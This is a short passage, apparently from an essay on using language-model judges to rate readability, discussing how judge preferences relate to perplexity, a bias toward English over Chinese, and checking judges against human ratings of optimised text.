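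*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) looked at a judge choosing between answers in different languages. The correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones when the difference in perplexity was the same. A readability judge could therefore be unfair to users who write in other languages, and its perplexities wouldn't reveal why.

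The modest correlation suggests that a judge can provide a check that differs from perplexity, which fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o gave poor ratings to most of the text that a search had optimised only for low perplexity, which it wouldn't have done if its ratings had simply followed predictability. A judge combined with a perplexity score is therefore likely to be more informative than two perplexity scores from similar models.

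Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring a panel's accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on its votes. For a readability judge, that set should include human ratings of text optimised to satisfy a judge. If Zhang and colleagues had tested GPT-4o only on text optimised for low perplexity, its false-positive rate would have appeared to be at most 5 percent.
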